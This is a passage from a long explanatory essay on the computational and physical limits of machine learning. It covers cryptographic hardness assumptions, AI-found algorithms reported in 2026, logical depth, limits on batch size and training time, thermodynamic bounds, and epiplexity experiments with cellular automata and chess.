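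Cryptographers design these rules to be hard to learn, while nature does not, but some rules that look much simpler are also hard if the assumption is right. A rule in *disjunctive normal form* is a list of conditions, any of which is enough, such as "fever and rash, or cough and chest pain". *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can learn all rules of this form that have a moderate number of conditions, provided that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard enough. LWE resembles noisy parity, but its arithmetic uses remainders after division by a number larger than 2. The result is about the hardest rules of this form, so a doctor's actual rule may be easy to learn.

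Proving such a limit would also settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* defines P as the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP as those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A computer can quickly check whether a rule fits a set of examples, so if P equalled NP, it could also quickly find a short rule that fits, whenever one exists. The bounds for fixed models imply that, with enough examples, this rule would predict new cases well. Every class of short, quickly computable rules would then be efficiently learnable, and encryption with short keys could not be secure. However, P could differ from NP even if all practical encryption were breakable.

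### Testing the believed limits against 2026

The limits for learners that see only averages, and for those with little memory, have been proven. The proofs of the cryptographic limits depend on an assumption. The hardness of noisy parity, the security of encryption and P ≠ NP are beliefs, and much of the support for them is that many capable people have failed to find fast algorithms. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch noted in a draft from about 2024 that such failures are "not mathematical evidence" (reproduced in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, AI systems tested several beliefs of this kind.

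One was the speed limit for multiplying whole numbers. The school method takes about *n*² steps to multiply two *n*-digit numbers. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that *n* log *n* steps would be enough, and Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this with an algorithm in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, published in 2021. Most experts thought no algorithm could be faster. That belief proved false in October 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that most of the other surprising results in the release "were at least supposed to be true. This one was not." The old belief still works as a practical forecast, because even for a number with as many digits as there are atoms in the universe,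 the new algorithm saves less than one part in 10⁵⁰. Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement enormous, because for large enough numbers it exceeds all the gains since 1971.

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the obvious method takes about *n*³ operations. Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to reach 2, since the answer has only *n*² entries. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October, and in November a proof that no method has a lower one. According to the proof, any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions for every *n* of at least 2. Gasarch had thought 9/4 might be the final value, but writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on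 Matrix Mult* (2026), "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be *proven optimal*."

This affects parity learning too, because Gaussian elimination can be reorganised to run about as fast as matrix multiplication. Learning a parity never required *n*³ steps, and for very large *n* about *n*^2.25 steps are now enough. Maier expects no change to practical computing. The new lower bound applies to matrix multiplication and doesn't show that learning a parity takes as many steps.

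The failure of the *exponential time hypothesis* matters more for conditional limits. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's new algorithm has an exponent of order *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*. The gain is again small at realistic sizes. But theorists had derived many other limits from the hypothesis, for example on how fast a program can find a group of people in a network who all know one another. Those limits may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. A limit on learning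 that depends on a cryptographic assumption could lose its support in the same way.

Something close to this happened in late November, when an AI system at Anthropic found a quasipolynomial algorithm for two variants of LWE with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm runs only on a quantum computer, which Quanta Magazine reports would need more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Still, Aaronson concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these variants can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The hardness result for rules in disjunctive normal form relies on ordinary LWE, which lacks the extra structure.

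In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved what had only been believed, that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is a sum of products of the matrix's entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs. The result settled Leslie Valiant's 1979 question about VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the bound as 2 to the power of a multiple of (log *n*)^(4/3), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Quanta Magazine.

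The best general method for learning noisy parities still takes almost exponential time, though nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible. In September 2026, *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* presented a new algorithm for a related task, certifying that no subset fits the labels much better than chance. The algorithm only matches the running times of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman and of Lyubashevsky. None of the forty groups of computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's catalogue of the October release, has noisy parity in its title, though one extends memory limits like Raz's to a problem with real numbers.

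## Steps that must come in order, and what physics adds

Many machines can share a large search. A thousand computers can test a list of encryption keys in about a thousandth of the time one would need. But extra machines can't shorten a chain of steps that must come in order. If learning contains long chains of such steps, it takes some minimum time however much hardware the learner has.

### Logical depth

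In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, published a measure called *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a computer takes to produce an object from its shortest description. The length of that description is the object's Kolmogorov complexity.

A deep object has a description much shorter than itself, but takes a long time to compute from that description. A million zeros are shallow, because the one-line program that prints them finishes almost at once. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains a copy of the record, and printing a copy is quick. In *Feasible Depth*, Doty and Moser describe the zeros as trivially organised and the coin tosses as completely unorganised.

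A long computation doesn't make its output deep. Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, give the example of a short program that runs for a long time and then prints a thousand zeros. The zeros are still shallow, because another short program prints them immediately.

The rough definition is misleading when an object's shortest program runs for a century but a program one bit longer takes a second, because it counts that object as deep. Bennett therefore added a margin of *s* bits (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023, *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*). The depth of *x* at significance level *s*, written *D*ₛ(*x*), is the least time in which a program at most *s* bits longer than the shortest one can produce *x*. If *D*ₛ(*x*) is a century, every program that produces *x* faster is more than *s* bits longer than the shortest one. Under Solomonoff's prior, which halves a program's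 weight for each extra bit, any such program has less than 2⁻ˢ of the shortest program's weight.

Semenov and colleagues prove that deep strings exist for any time limit, say 10³⁰ steps. Their proof uses the alphabetically first string of 1,000 bits that no program shorter than 1,000 bits prints within the limit. Such a string exists because there are more strings of 1,000 bits than there are shorter programs. A short program can find it by running every program shorter than 1,000 bits for 10³⁰ steps and choosing the first 1,000-bit string that none of them printed. The string therefore has a short description, but no short program prints it quickly.

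### Time-lock puzzles

A more practical example from cryptography is the *time-lock puzzle*, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996 as a way to keep a message secret until some future time. The solver starts with 2 and, *T* times in a row, squares the current number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a number *n*. The final number unlocks the message.

With *n* = 77 the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, and the thousandth squaring gives 9. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of the work, because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. A thousand squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60, so the answer is the remainder of 2¹⁶, which takes only four squarings. Factoring 77 is easy, but if *n* is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, nobody knows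 a practical way to find them, or any other way to shorten the chain.

In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle with a 617-digit *n* and about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Because he knew the factors of *n*, Rivest himself needed only a few thousand multiplications. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running a single processor core for about three and a half years. Another team, using specially configured hardware, needed about two months. Both did all the squarings, but did each one faster than Rivest had expected, so the puzzle fixes only the number of steps and the time depends on the hardware and software used.

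Nobody has proved that the chain can't be shortened, and a fast factoring method would shorten it. Theorists have proved more generally that a computer can solve some problems in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*² steps, according to Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). The paper also points out that such statements make sense only for an endless series of questions, because the fastest program for any single question just prints the answer.

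Bennett's definition avoids this by limiting the length of the program. The 617-digit answer to Rivest's puzzle is not deep on its own, because a program that simply prints it is about as short as one that contains *n* and computes it. The answer is deep only relative to *n*, and only if no shortcut exists. Given *n*, a program that squares 80 trillion times is very short, but every known fast program has to contain either the answer or a factor of *n*.

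### The slow growth law

Bennett also proved that a fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep one only with very small probability. This is the *slow growth law*. Suppose a machine starts with *x* and runs a program chosen by coin tosses, which stops after *t* steps and outputs *y*. For any two significance levels *s*₂ > *s*₁,

Pr[ *D*ₛ₂(*y*) > *D*ₛ₁(*x*) + *t* + *c*₁ ] < 2^(−(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + *c*₂),

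where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. In words, the output is almost never deeper than the input by more than the running time. If the two levels are 100 bits apart, the chance of an exception is about one in 10³⁰, apart from the constant.

To see why, join a fast description of *x* to the coin-toss program. Together they are a fast description of *y*. If *y* is deep all the same, that description must be much longer than necessary, so the coin tosses must contain at least about *s*₂ − *s*₁ bits of redundancy. Only a fraction 2^(−(*s*₂ − *s*₁)) of coin-toss sequences can be compressed that much. (Bennett's proof uses a slightly different definition, in which the program itself must be nearly incompressible.)

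A version for infinite sequences appears in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024), which shows that a computer with an endless supply of random bits has probability zero of producing a "strongly deep" sequence, meaning one whose shortest descriptions take longer to run than any time limit a computer could calculate. By that standard, every sequence that a program can print is shallow, including the digits of π. The result therefore has little bearing on machines that learn chess, for which the finite version is the relevant one.

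OneManyNone argued that no network comes to know a lot by luck. The slow growth law, a theorem, quantifies how much luck that would take. An untrained network has random weights, so it is shallow. If skill at physics is deep and the training data are shallow, training must take a number of steps roughly equal to the skill's depth.

Both of those conditions can fail. Human text may already be deep, because people spent centuries working out what it contains, and Bennett suggested that DNA is deep because evolution took so long to produce it. A learner that starts from deep data can become deep quickly, and copying a trained network takes almost no time. The law is also stated in terms of steps on a single machine. A computer a million times faster finishes them in a millionth of the time, and several computers can often divide the steps among themselves, although not in a time-lock puzzle.

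The larger problem is that nobody knows how deep physics or chess is. Doty and Moser note that no program can compute logical depth in general. Upper limits are easier to find, because the running time of any short program that produces the result is one. The rules of chess are short, and programs have trained themselves from the rules to superhuman strength in an afternoon, so play at that level is no deeper than an afternoon of work on that hardware. Perfect play may be far deeper, or it may be shallow and computable by a fast method nobody has found.

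Guesses about depth have turned out wrong before. In 1979 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman gave the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1 as an example of a number that is short to describe but takes great effort to compute. A laptop with modern factoring software now finds it in seconds.

### Learning one term at a time

Order also matters in training ordinary neural networks. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies networks that see *d* random inputs, each +1 or −1, and must learn a function of only a few of them. One example is the "staircase" function.

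*z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄,

and another is its last term alone, *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄, which is a parity of four bits. Both depend on the same four inputs. But gradient descent, using one fresh example per step, learns the staircase in about *d* steps and the single product in about *d*³. With 100 inputs that is a hundred steps against a million, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

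The staircase is easier because its first term gives a strong signal about *z*₁. Once the network has picked up *z*₁, the term *z*₁*z*₂ makes *z*₂ easy to find, and each later term does the same for the next input. With the single product, the network has to find all four inputs together, from a signal of order *d*^(−3/2), which is a thousandth when *d* is 100.

Abbe and colleagues measure this with *leap complexity*. They order the function's terms so that the largest number of new inputs added by any one term is as small as possible, and that number is the leap. The staircase has leap 1 and the single product has leap 4. A function of leap *k* takes about *d*^(*k*−1) steps to learn, or about *d* steps if *k* is 1.

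In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons and *d* = 100 inputs learned a sum of four products. The products contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, and each included all the inputs of the one before. The error fell in stages, with a long plateau before each drop. The network learned the single input in roughly *d* steps, the next two products, which each add four inputs, in about *d*³ steps each, and the last, which adds five, in about *d*⁴.

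Intermediate terms can therefore speed up learning a lot. A product of eight inputs out of 100 takes on the order of 10¹⁴ steps to learn, but only 10⁶ if the target also includes the product of the first four of those inputs. A teacher can make the hard parts of a target learnable by making sure the easier parts appear in the data.

The general rule is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks, inputs that follow a bell curve, a particular family of functions and a somewhat modified training procedure. The rule also applies to only one way of training. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), networks can escape a closely related limit by reusing examples or by using a different measure of error. *The Generative Leap* (2025) shows that, for bell-curve inputs, functions that stay hard for every efficient method of a broad type are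 rare. A small random change to the function nearly always makes it learnable from a number of examples proportional to *d*.

### When more machines stop helping

Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. Engineers can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches. Averaging over a larger batch gives a more reliable direction, which allows bigger steps, and a thousand machines can each process part of the batch at the same time.

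Larger batches reduce the number of training steps only up to a point. *Power Lines* (2025) describes the trade-off for language models, whose training data are counted in tokens. When batches are small, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps and leaves the total number of tokens the same. When batches are larger, doubling cuts the steps by less than half. Let *D* be the fewest tokens that can reach a given skill, using very small batches, and *S* the fewest steps, using enormous ones. The *critical batch size* is *D*/*S*. By the formula for this trade-off, a run at that batch size needs 2*D* tokens and 2*S* steps. A run at ten times the critical size needs 11*D* tokens and still takes 1.1*S* steps, and adding more machines cannot bring the steps below *S*.

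The critical batch size grows with the amount of data. *Power Lines* quotes a fit from a model with 302 million weights, in which the critical size in tokens is 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For a run on 10 trillion tokens, that gives batches of about 30 million tokens and 340,000 steps. A run on a hundred times as much data would need about 11 times as many steps, so the chain of steps grows much more slowly than the data.

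These figures depend on the training method. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the same fit gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on that many tokens with a different method, using batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Going from the smallest batches to the largest cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to about 5,000 and hardly changed the final error, so the critical size for that method was above 2 million tokens.

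The work within each step must also happen in sequence, because each layer of a network needs the output of the layer before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, combined both sequences to estimate the largest possible training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simplified version for a network of 120 layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer. Each step goes forward through the network and then back, which requires 480 rounds of communication between chips. If each round takes at least 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.

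Three months therefore allow about 1.8 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model that could finish training in that time has nearly 400 trillion weights. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations, some 400,000 times as many as the largest run known in 2024. More chips wouldn't raise this limit, because the time is spent waiting for signals.

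Well before that, once training runs exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, chips would spend more and more of their time waiting for data. In 2024 Epoch AI expected training runs to reach that size in about three years. If the critical batch size grows as fast as the *Power Lines* fit suggests, the slowdown starts with runs about a hundred times larger, near 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

Epoch AI's ceiling is a limit of current methods and equipment. Larger batches, networks with fewer layers or faster communication would raise it, but communication delays have improved more slowly than any other important hardware property since 2017. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, so in a building a few hundred metres across, most of the delay comes from the equipment. Doubling the training time quadruples the ceiling, but runs rarely last more than six months because the hardware and software may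 be out of date by the end. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

### Energy and quantum limits

Physics sets limits that no change of method can avoid. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

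Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, apply this to learning. They measure how many bits of structure a learner takes in about its environment per joule it uses. This measure is based on epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. For a machine that keeps reusing the same memory, they derive a maximum of one bit per *kT* ln 2 of heat, the same as Landauer's figure.

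The condition about memory matters because a machine with blank memory can copy information into it while releasing arbitrarily little heat, since copying onto a blank erases nothing. Takahashi and Hayashi point out that someone had to prepare the blank memory, and that the heat approaches zero only as the copying becomes infinitely slow.

Present hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Takahashi and Hayashi assume that a chip performs 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule during training. At Landauer's limit, the energy used for one of those operations would be enough to erase 1.4 billion bits. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would be using about a million times the minimum energy.

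They also work through an example with two language models from the Pythia series, one with 410 million weights and one with 1 billion, both trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The larger model encodes a test text at 2.98 bits per token, and the smaller one at 3.44. Over a billion tokens the larger model saves 450 million bits, and training it took about 4.4 billion joules more. That is a tenth of a bit per joule, which is lower than Landauer's figure by a factor of more than 10²¹. The comparison is loose because the ratio depends on the length of the test text. A text a thousand times longer would give 100 bits per joule for the same two models.

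Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can change. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level needs at least *h*/(4*E*) seconds to change into a clearly different state, where *h* is Planck's constant. This allows about 6 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule the system contains, not each joule it uses up. A system with 700 joules available for computing, as much as an H100 chip uses each second, could in principle make 4 × 10³⁶ changes per second, while the chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. An arithmetic operation consists of many such changes, perhaps thousands, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference.

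### Thermodynamic limits on training time

Landauer's limit and the quantum limit apply to any computer, but some physicists have looked for limits specific to training. In *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023) treat a network's weights as a moving point and ask how quickly that point can move from its starting position to its final one.

Under gradient descent with very small steps and no noise, the training error falls at a rate equal to the square of the speed at which the weights move. If the weights cover a distance *L* in time *T*, their average squared speed is at least (*L*/*T*)², so the error must fall by at least *L*²/*T*. Training time is therefore at least *L*² divided by the drop in error. For example, if the weights move 10 units and the error falls by 5, training takes at least 20 units of time, and it takes exactly 20 only if the weights move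 in a straight line at constant speed. When there is noise, the same kind of bound holds, but entropy production replaces the drop in error.

Seroussi and colleagues tested this on a small image-recognition network with five trainable layers, using up to 5,000 images from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. At the very start, the error fell sharply but accuracy hardly improved, which was inefficient by this measure. After that, training took longer than the minimum by a roughly constant factor, regardless of the number of images, and the weights followed nearly straight paths.

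This does not mean that the network learned nearly as fast as possible. The bound takes the final weights as given, and other weights closer to the starting ones might do the task just as well. The networks tested also did the task poorly, with at most about 47 percent accuracy. A higher learning rate, meaning larger steps, lowers the minimum number of steps in proportion, until the steps are too large for the theory to apply. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) rearranges the inequality to derive the least entropy that learning must produce in a given time, a minimum that doubles when the time is halved.

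*Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (Kobayashi and Dechant, 2026) bounds how fast a model's weights can gain *Fisher information* about the process that generated the data. Fisher information measures how precisely one could estimate an unknown quantity, such as the slope of a line, from the weights. The paper tests the bound on simple regression problems, not on deep networks. In one test, a model with a single weight learned the slope of a line from noisy points, in batches of 100. Its rate of learning peaked at the bound, which was 400 units per step. Each point carries 4 units, so at its peak the model was taking in all the information in each batch.

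## How a program can learn from rules alone

AlphaZero starts with only the rules of chess and a network with random weights, and becomes stronger than any human player by playing against itself. By the two standard measures of information, it gains almost none from these games.

### What computation cannot add

Shannon's theory of information includes a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. Suppose some data *X* depends on an unknown *W*, and a computer works out *Y* from *X* alone. Then *Y* has no more mutual information with *W* than *X* does:

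*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*).

In a blurred photograph of a number plate, the last digit may be equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. Software can redraw the digit as a sharp 8, but any guess it makes from the photograph alone will be wrong half the time.

The inequality applies only if the computer uses nothing else that depends on *W*. Software that can look up the car in a register may get the digit right. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes the same point about models that train on data they generate. The inequality applies while that loop is closed, but a verifier or environment correlated with the original source opens it. Random numbers generated inside the loop don't open it, because they carry no information about the source.

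This doesn't explain how AlphaZero learned chess. Its verifier is the rules, which decide who won each game, and it had those from the start. In Shannon's theory, an answer carries information only if it was uncertain. Whether a position is won follows from the rules, so the right answer already has probability 1, and finding it yields log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity gives nearly the same result. If a program *f* turns *x* into *y*, then "run *f* on *x*" is a description of *y*, so *K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c* for some constant *c*. A training program produces a trained chess network from the rules and a random seed, the number a computer uses to generate random-looking choices. The network's complexity is therefore at most about the combined length of the rules, the training program and the seed.

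*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes and AlphaZero's network at tens of millions of weights. At 4 bytes each, 25 million weights fill 100 megabytes. If the training program fills 100 kilobytes, it describes the network in about a thousandth of that space, provided the training run is exactly repeatable. Otherwise, the description must also include whatever varied by chance.

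### The scandal of deduction

This puzzle has an older form in philosophy. One standard account measures a statement's information by the possibilities it excludes, so a statement of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The conclusion of a valid deduction excludes no possibility that the premises left open, so it adds no information.

The philosopher Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing objectively new compared with the axioms of geometry, although it may be "psychologically new". Michael Dummett objected that, on accounts of this kind, mathematics would be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper". Jaakko Hintikka called the problem a "scandal of deduction", as D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) recount in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*.

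Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Some possibilities that a statement seems to leave open turn out, after some reasoning, to be impossible. According to Hintikka, in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, *surface information* takes these apparent possibilities into account and *depth information* leaves them out. Deduction increases surface information by removing apparent possibilities, but it never changes depth information.

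For example, suppose that every villager has a taller neighbour in the same village. Nobody is taller than themselves, and if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. These rules make a village of three people impossible, although it may seem possible at first. Any villager has a taller neighbour, who also has a taller neighbour, and so on. Nobody can appear twice in this chain, so the third person's taller neighbour must be a fourth person. Ruling out the three-person village increases surface information. In Hintikka's account, the increase comes from steps like these, which bring new individuals into the argument.

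D'Agostino and Floridi object that Hintikka's account treats too few deductions as informative. Propositional logic deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". In this logic, Hintikka's two measures are equal, so every inference counts as uninformative. The justification is that a mechanical procedure can check whether any such inference is valid by trying every combination of true and false. But 100 statements have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and if P differs from NP, no method is fast in every case.

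A sudoku is a problem of this kind. Working out who wins from a given chess position is another, in principle, because the game is finite. On Hintikka's account, someone who solved chess would gain no information. Hintikka had argued that a measure of information is absurd if nobody can calculate it, and D'Agostino and Floridi reply that a measure nobody can calculate in practice is absurd too.

One proposal is to grade deductions by how much temporary supposition they require. A sudoku player who thinks "suppose this cell is a 4" is using information the puzzle did not supply. Deductions that need no suppositions count as uninformative, and a computer can check them in time proportional to the square of their length. Each further level of nested suppositions makes a deduction more informative, but finding it takes more computation. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) extend the approach to statements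 about individuals, which were Hintikka's main concern.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues also define a measure of information that depends on how much computation it takes to obtain, but their measure applies to data and the networks that learn from it.

Imagine sending someone a large file in two parts. The first part is a program that gives a probability to every possible file. The second part picks out the actual file, which takes log₂(1/*p*) bits if the program gave that file probability *p*. A longer program is worth sending if its better predictions save more bits in the second part than it adds to the first. For data *X* from some random source, Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit *T*, and choose the program *P*\* that minimises the expected total,

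|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))],

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits. The length of *P*\* is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the expected length of the second part is its *time-bounded entropy*.

Suppose a source produces a million bits. A 100-bit program that treats each bit as a coin toss leaves a million bits of surprise, so program length and surprise total 1,000,100 bits. A 50,000-bit program that contains many of the source's patterns leaves 500,000 bits of surprise, for a total of 550,000, so it is the better choice. The epiplexity is then 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500,000. Now suppose a 1,000-bit program could predict every bit but would take a century to run. Both values stay the same for an observer who has only a day, because the program can't finish in time, but for an observer who has a century, the epiplexity falls to 1,000 bits and the entropy to zero.

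In Finzi and colleagues' explanation of AlphaZero, a short program with unlimited time could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, so the best strategy contains little information. No computer could finish that search, so a program that has to move within minutes needs a substitute, which AlphaZero's millions of weights provide. Logical depth measures the short program's running time, while epiplexity measures the length of the program an observer needs when that much time is not available.

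Mathematics is similar. kothasuhas points out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* that a short program can produce every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts, by generating all possible strings and checking each one. The set of theorems therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity. A learner with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stores the most common patterns in proofs.

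### Easy forwards, random backwards

For an observer with limited time, the order in which data arrives can matter, even though the total information in *X* and *Y* under Shannon's measure is the same whichever comes first. This can happen with a *one-way function*, which a computer can calculate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. Multiplying large primes is probably an example. Someone who reads the two primes first can predict every digit of their product, but someone who reads the product first has no known practical way to predict the primes, even though the product determines them.

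Finzi and colleagues prove a general version. Let *X* be *n* random bits and let *Y* = *f*(*X*), where *f* is a one-way function that produces each *n*-bit string from exactly one input. Encoding *X* first takes *n* bits, and *Y* then takes almost no more. Encoding *Y* first also takes *n* bits, because *Y* is just as random as *X*, but *X* then takes at least *c* log₂ *n* more bits, for any constant *c*, once *n* is large enough.

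To see why, suppose a fast program that has seen *Y* gives the true *X* a probability of *q* on average. Drawing one guess from that program would reverse *f* with probability *q*. Since *f* is one-way, *q* must eventually fall below 1/*nᶜ*, so the average surprise is at least log₂(*nᶜ*) = *c* log₂ *n*. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

Computation can also create apparent randomness. A secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is little more than that. But a fast learner finds no pattern in the output, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and it has almost no epiplexity.

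### Estimating both quantities from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every fast program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and choose the ones that give the shortest two-part code. A network's *loss* is its average surprise at the next token. They estimate time-bounded entropy as the final loss multiplied by the number of tokens in the data, and epiplexity as the area between the loss curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. A million fresh tokens then have a time-bounded entropy of 2 million bits.

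The area approximates the length of the trained network because the network can be transmitted through its training data. The sender encodes each training token using the network's current predictions, and the receiver decodes the token and trains an identical copy of the network on it. By the end, the receiver has both the trained network and the training data. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network from the total number sent leaves roughly the length of the network. The loss never falls on random data and falls almost at once on very simple data, so the area is small for both.

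The subtraction isn't rigorous, because the difference between two upper limits may not be an upper limit. In a stricter method, a teacher network generates training data for a student network, and the figure depends on how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The area method typically gives a figure several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. With either method, a shorter program that nobody has tried may predict the data equally well within the same time.

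### Cellular automata

The clearest experiments use *elementary cellular automata*. A row of cells holds zeros and ones, and at each step a cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so eight bits specify a rule.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the networks learned quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the loss never improved, so the entropy was as high as possible and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. This rule produces small patterns that move along the row and collide, and a network can learn how they behave. All three rules are equally short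 and ran for the same number of steps, so neither the length of the rule nor the number of steps explains the difference.

Rule 30 also behaves like a one-way function. Networks reached the lowest possible loss when predicting it eight steps forwards, but not eight steps backwards.

Another experiment varied the computing budget. Some networks directly predicted the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. With small budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter code, and epiplexity rose with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned the short rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where the short program, if there is one, is far too slow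 to run.

A network can even learn a skill that the program generating its data does not use. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first, but a reader who wants to predict the name must work it out from the clues. In one experiment, a program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table of the chances that one symbol follows another. The networks saw only part of the table. They learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far, although the generating program never estimates anything. Epiplexity was higher than when the networks saw the whole table or none of it.

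Finzi and colleagues explain self-play by analogy with these simpler systems, where a short rule also generates all the data. They did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity.

### Chess games in two orders

An experiment with chess tested the effect of the order in which networks read the data, using games people had played on the website Lichess. One set of networks read the moves of each game and then the final position. The other set read the final position first and then had to predict the moves that led to it. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million weights and trained on about 5 billion characters.

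The two versions contain the same Shannon information, but it is easier to work out the position from the moves than to guess the moves from the position. The versions gave similar results with small computing budgets. With larger budgets, the version with the position first had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning that the networks predicted it less well but learned more structure from it.

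Finzi and colleagues then trained a 10-million-weight network of each kind on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples for each. Both kinds did about equally well on hard chess puzzles. The extra structure did help with sorting positions into nine classes, from clearly lost to clearly won, where the network that had read the position first was significantly more accurate.

### Does more structure mean more useful structure?

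Epiplexity measures all the structure a network learns, useful or not. For example, knowing how patterns collide under rule 54 is unlikely to help with chess. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task, but suggest that more structure gives a network more to reuse.

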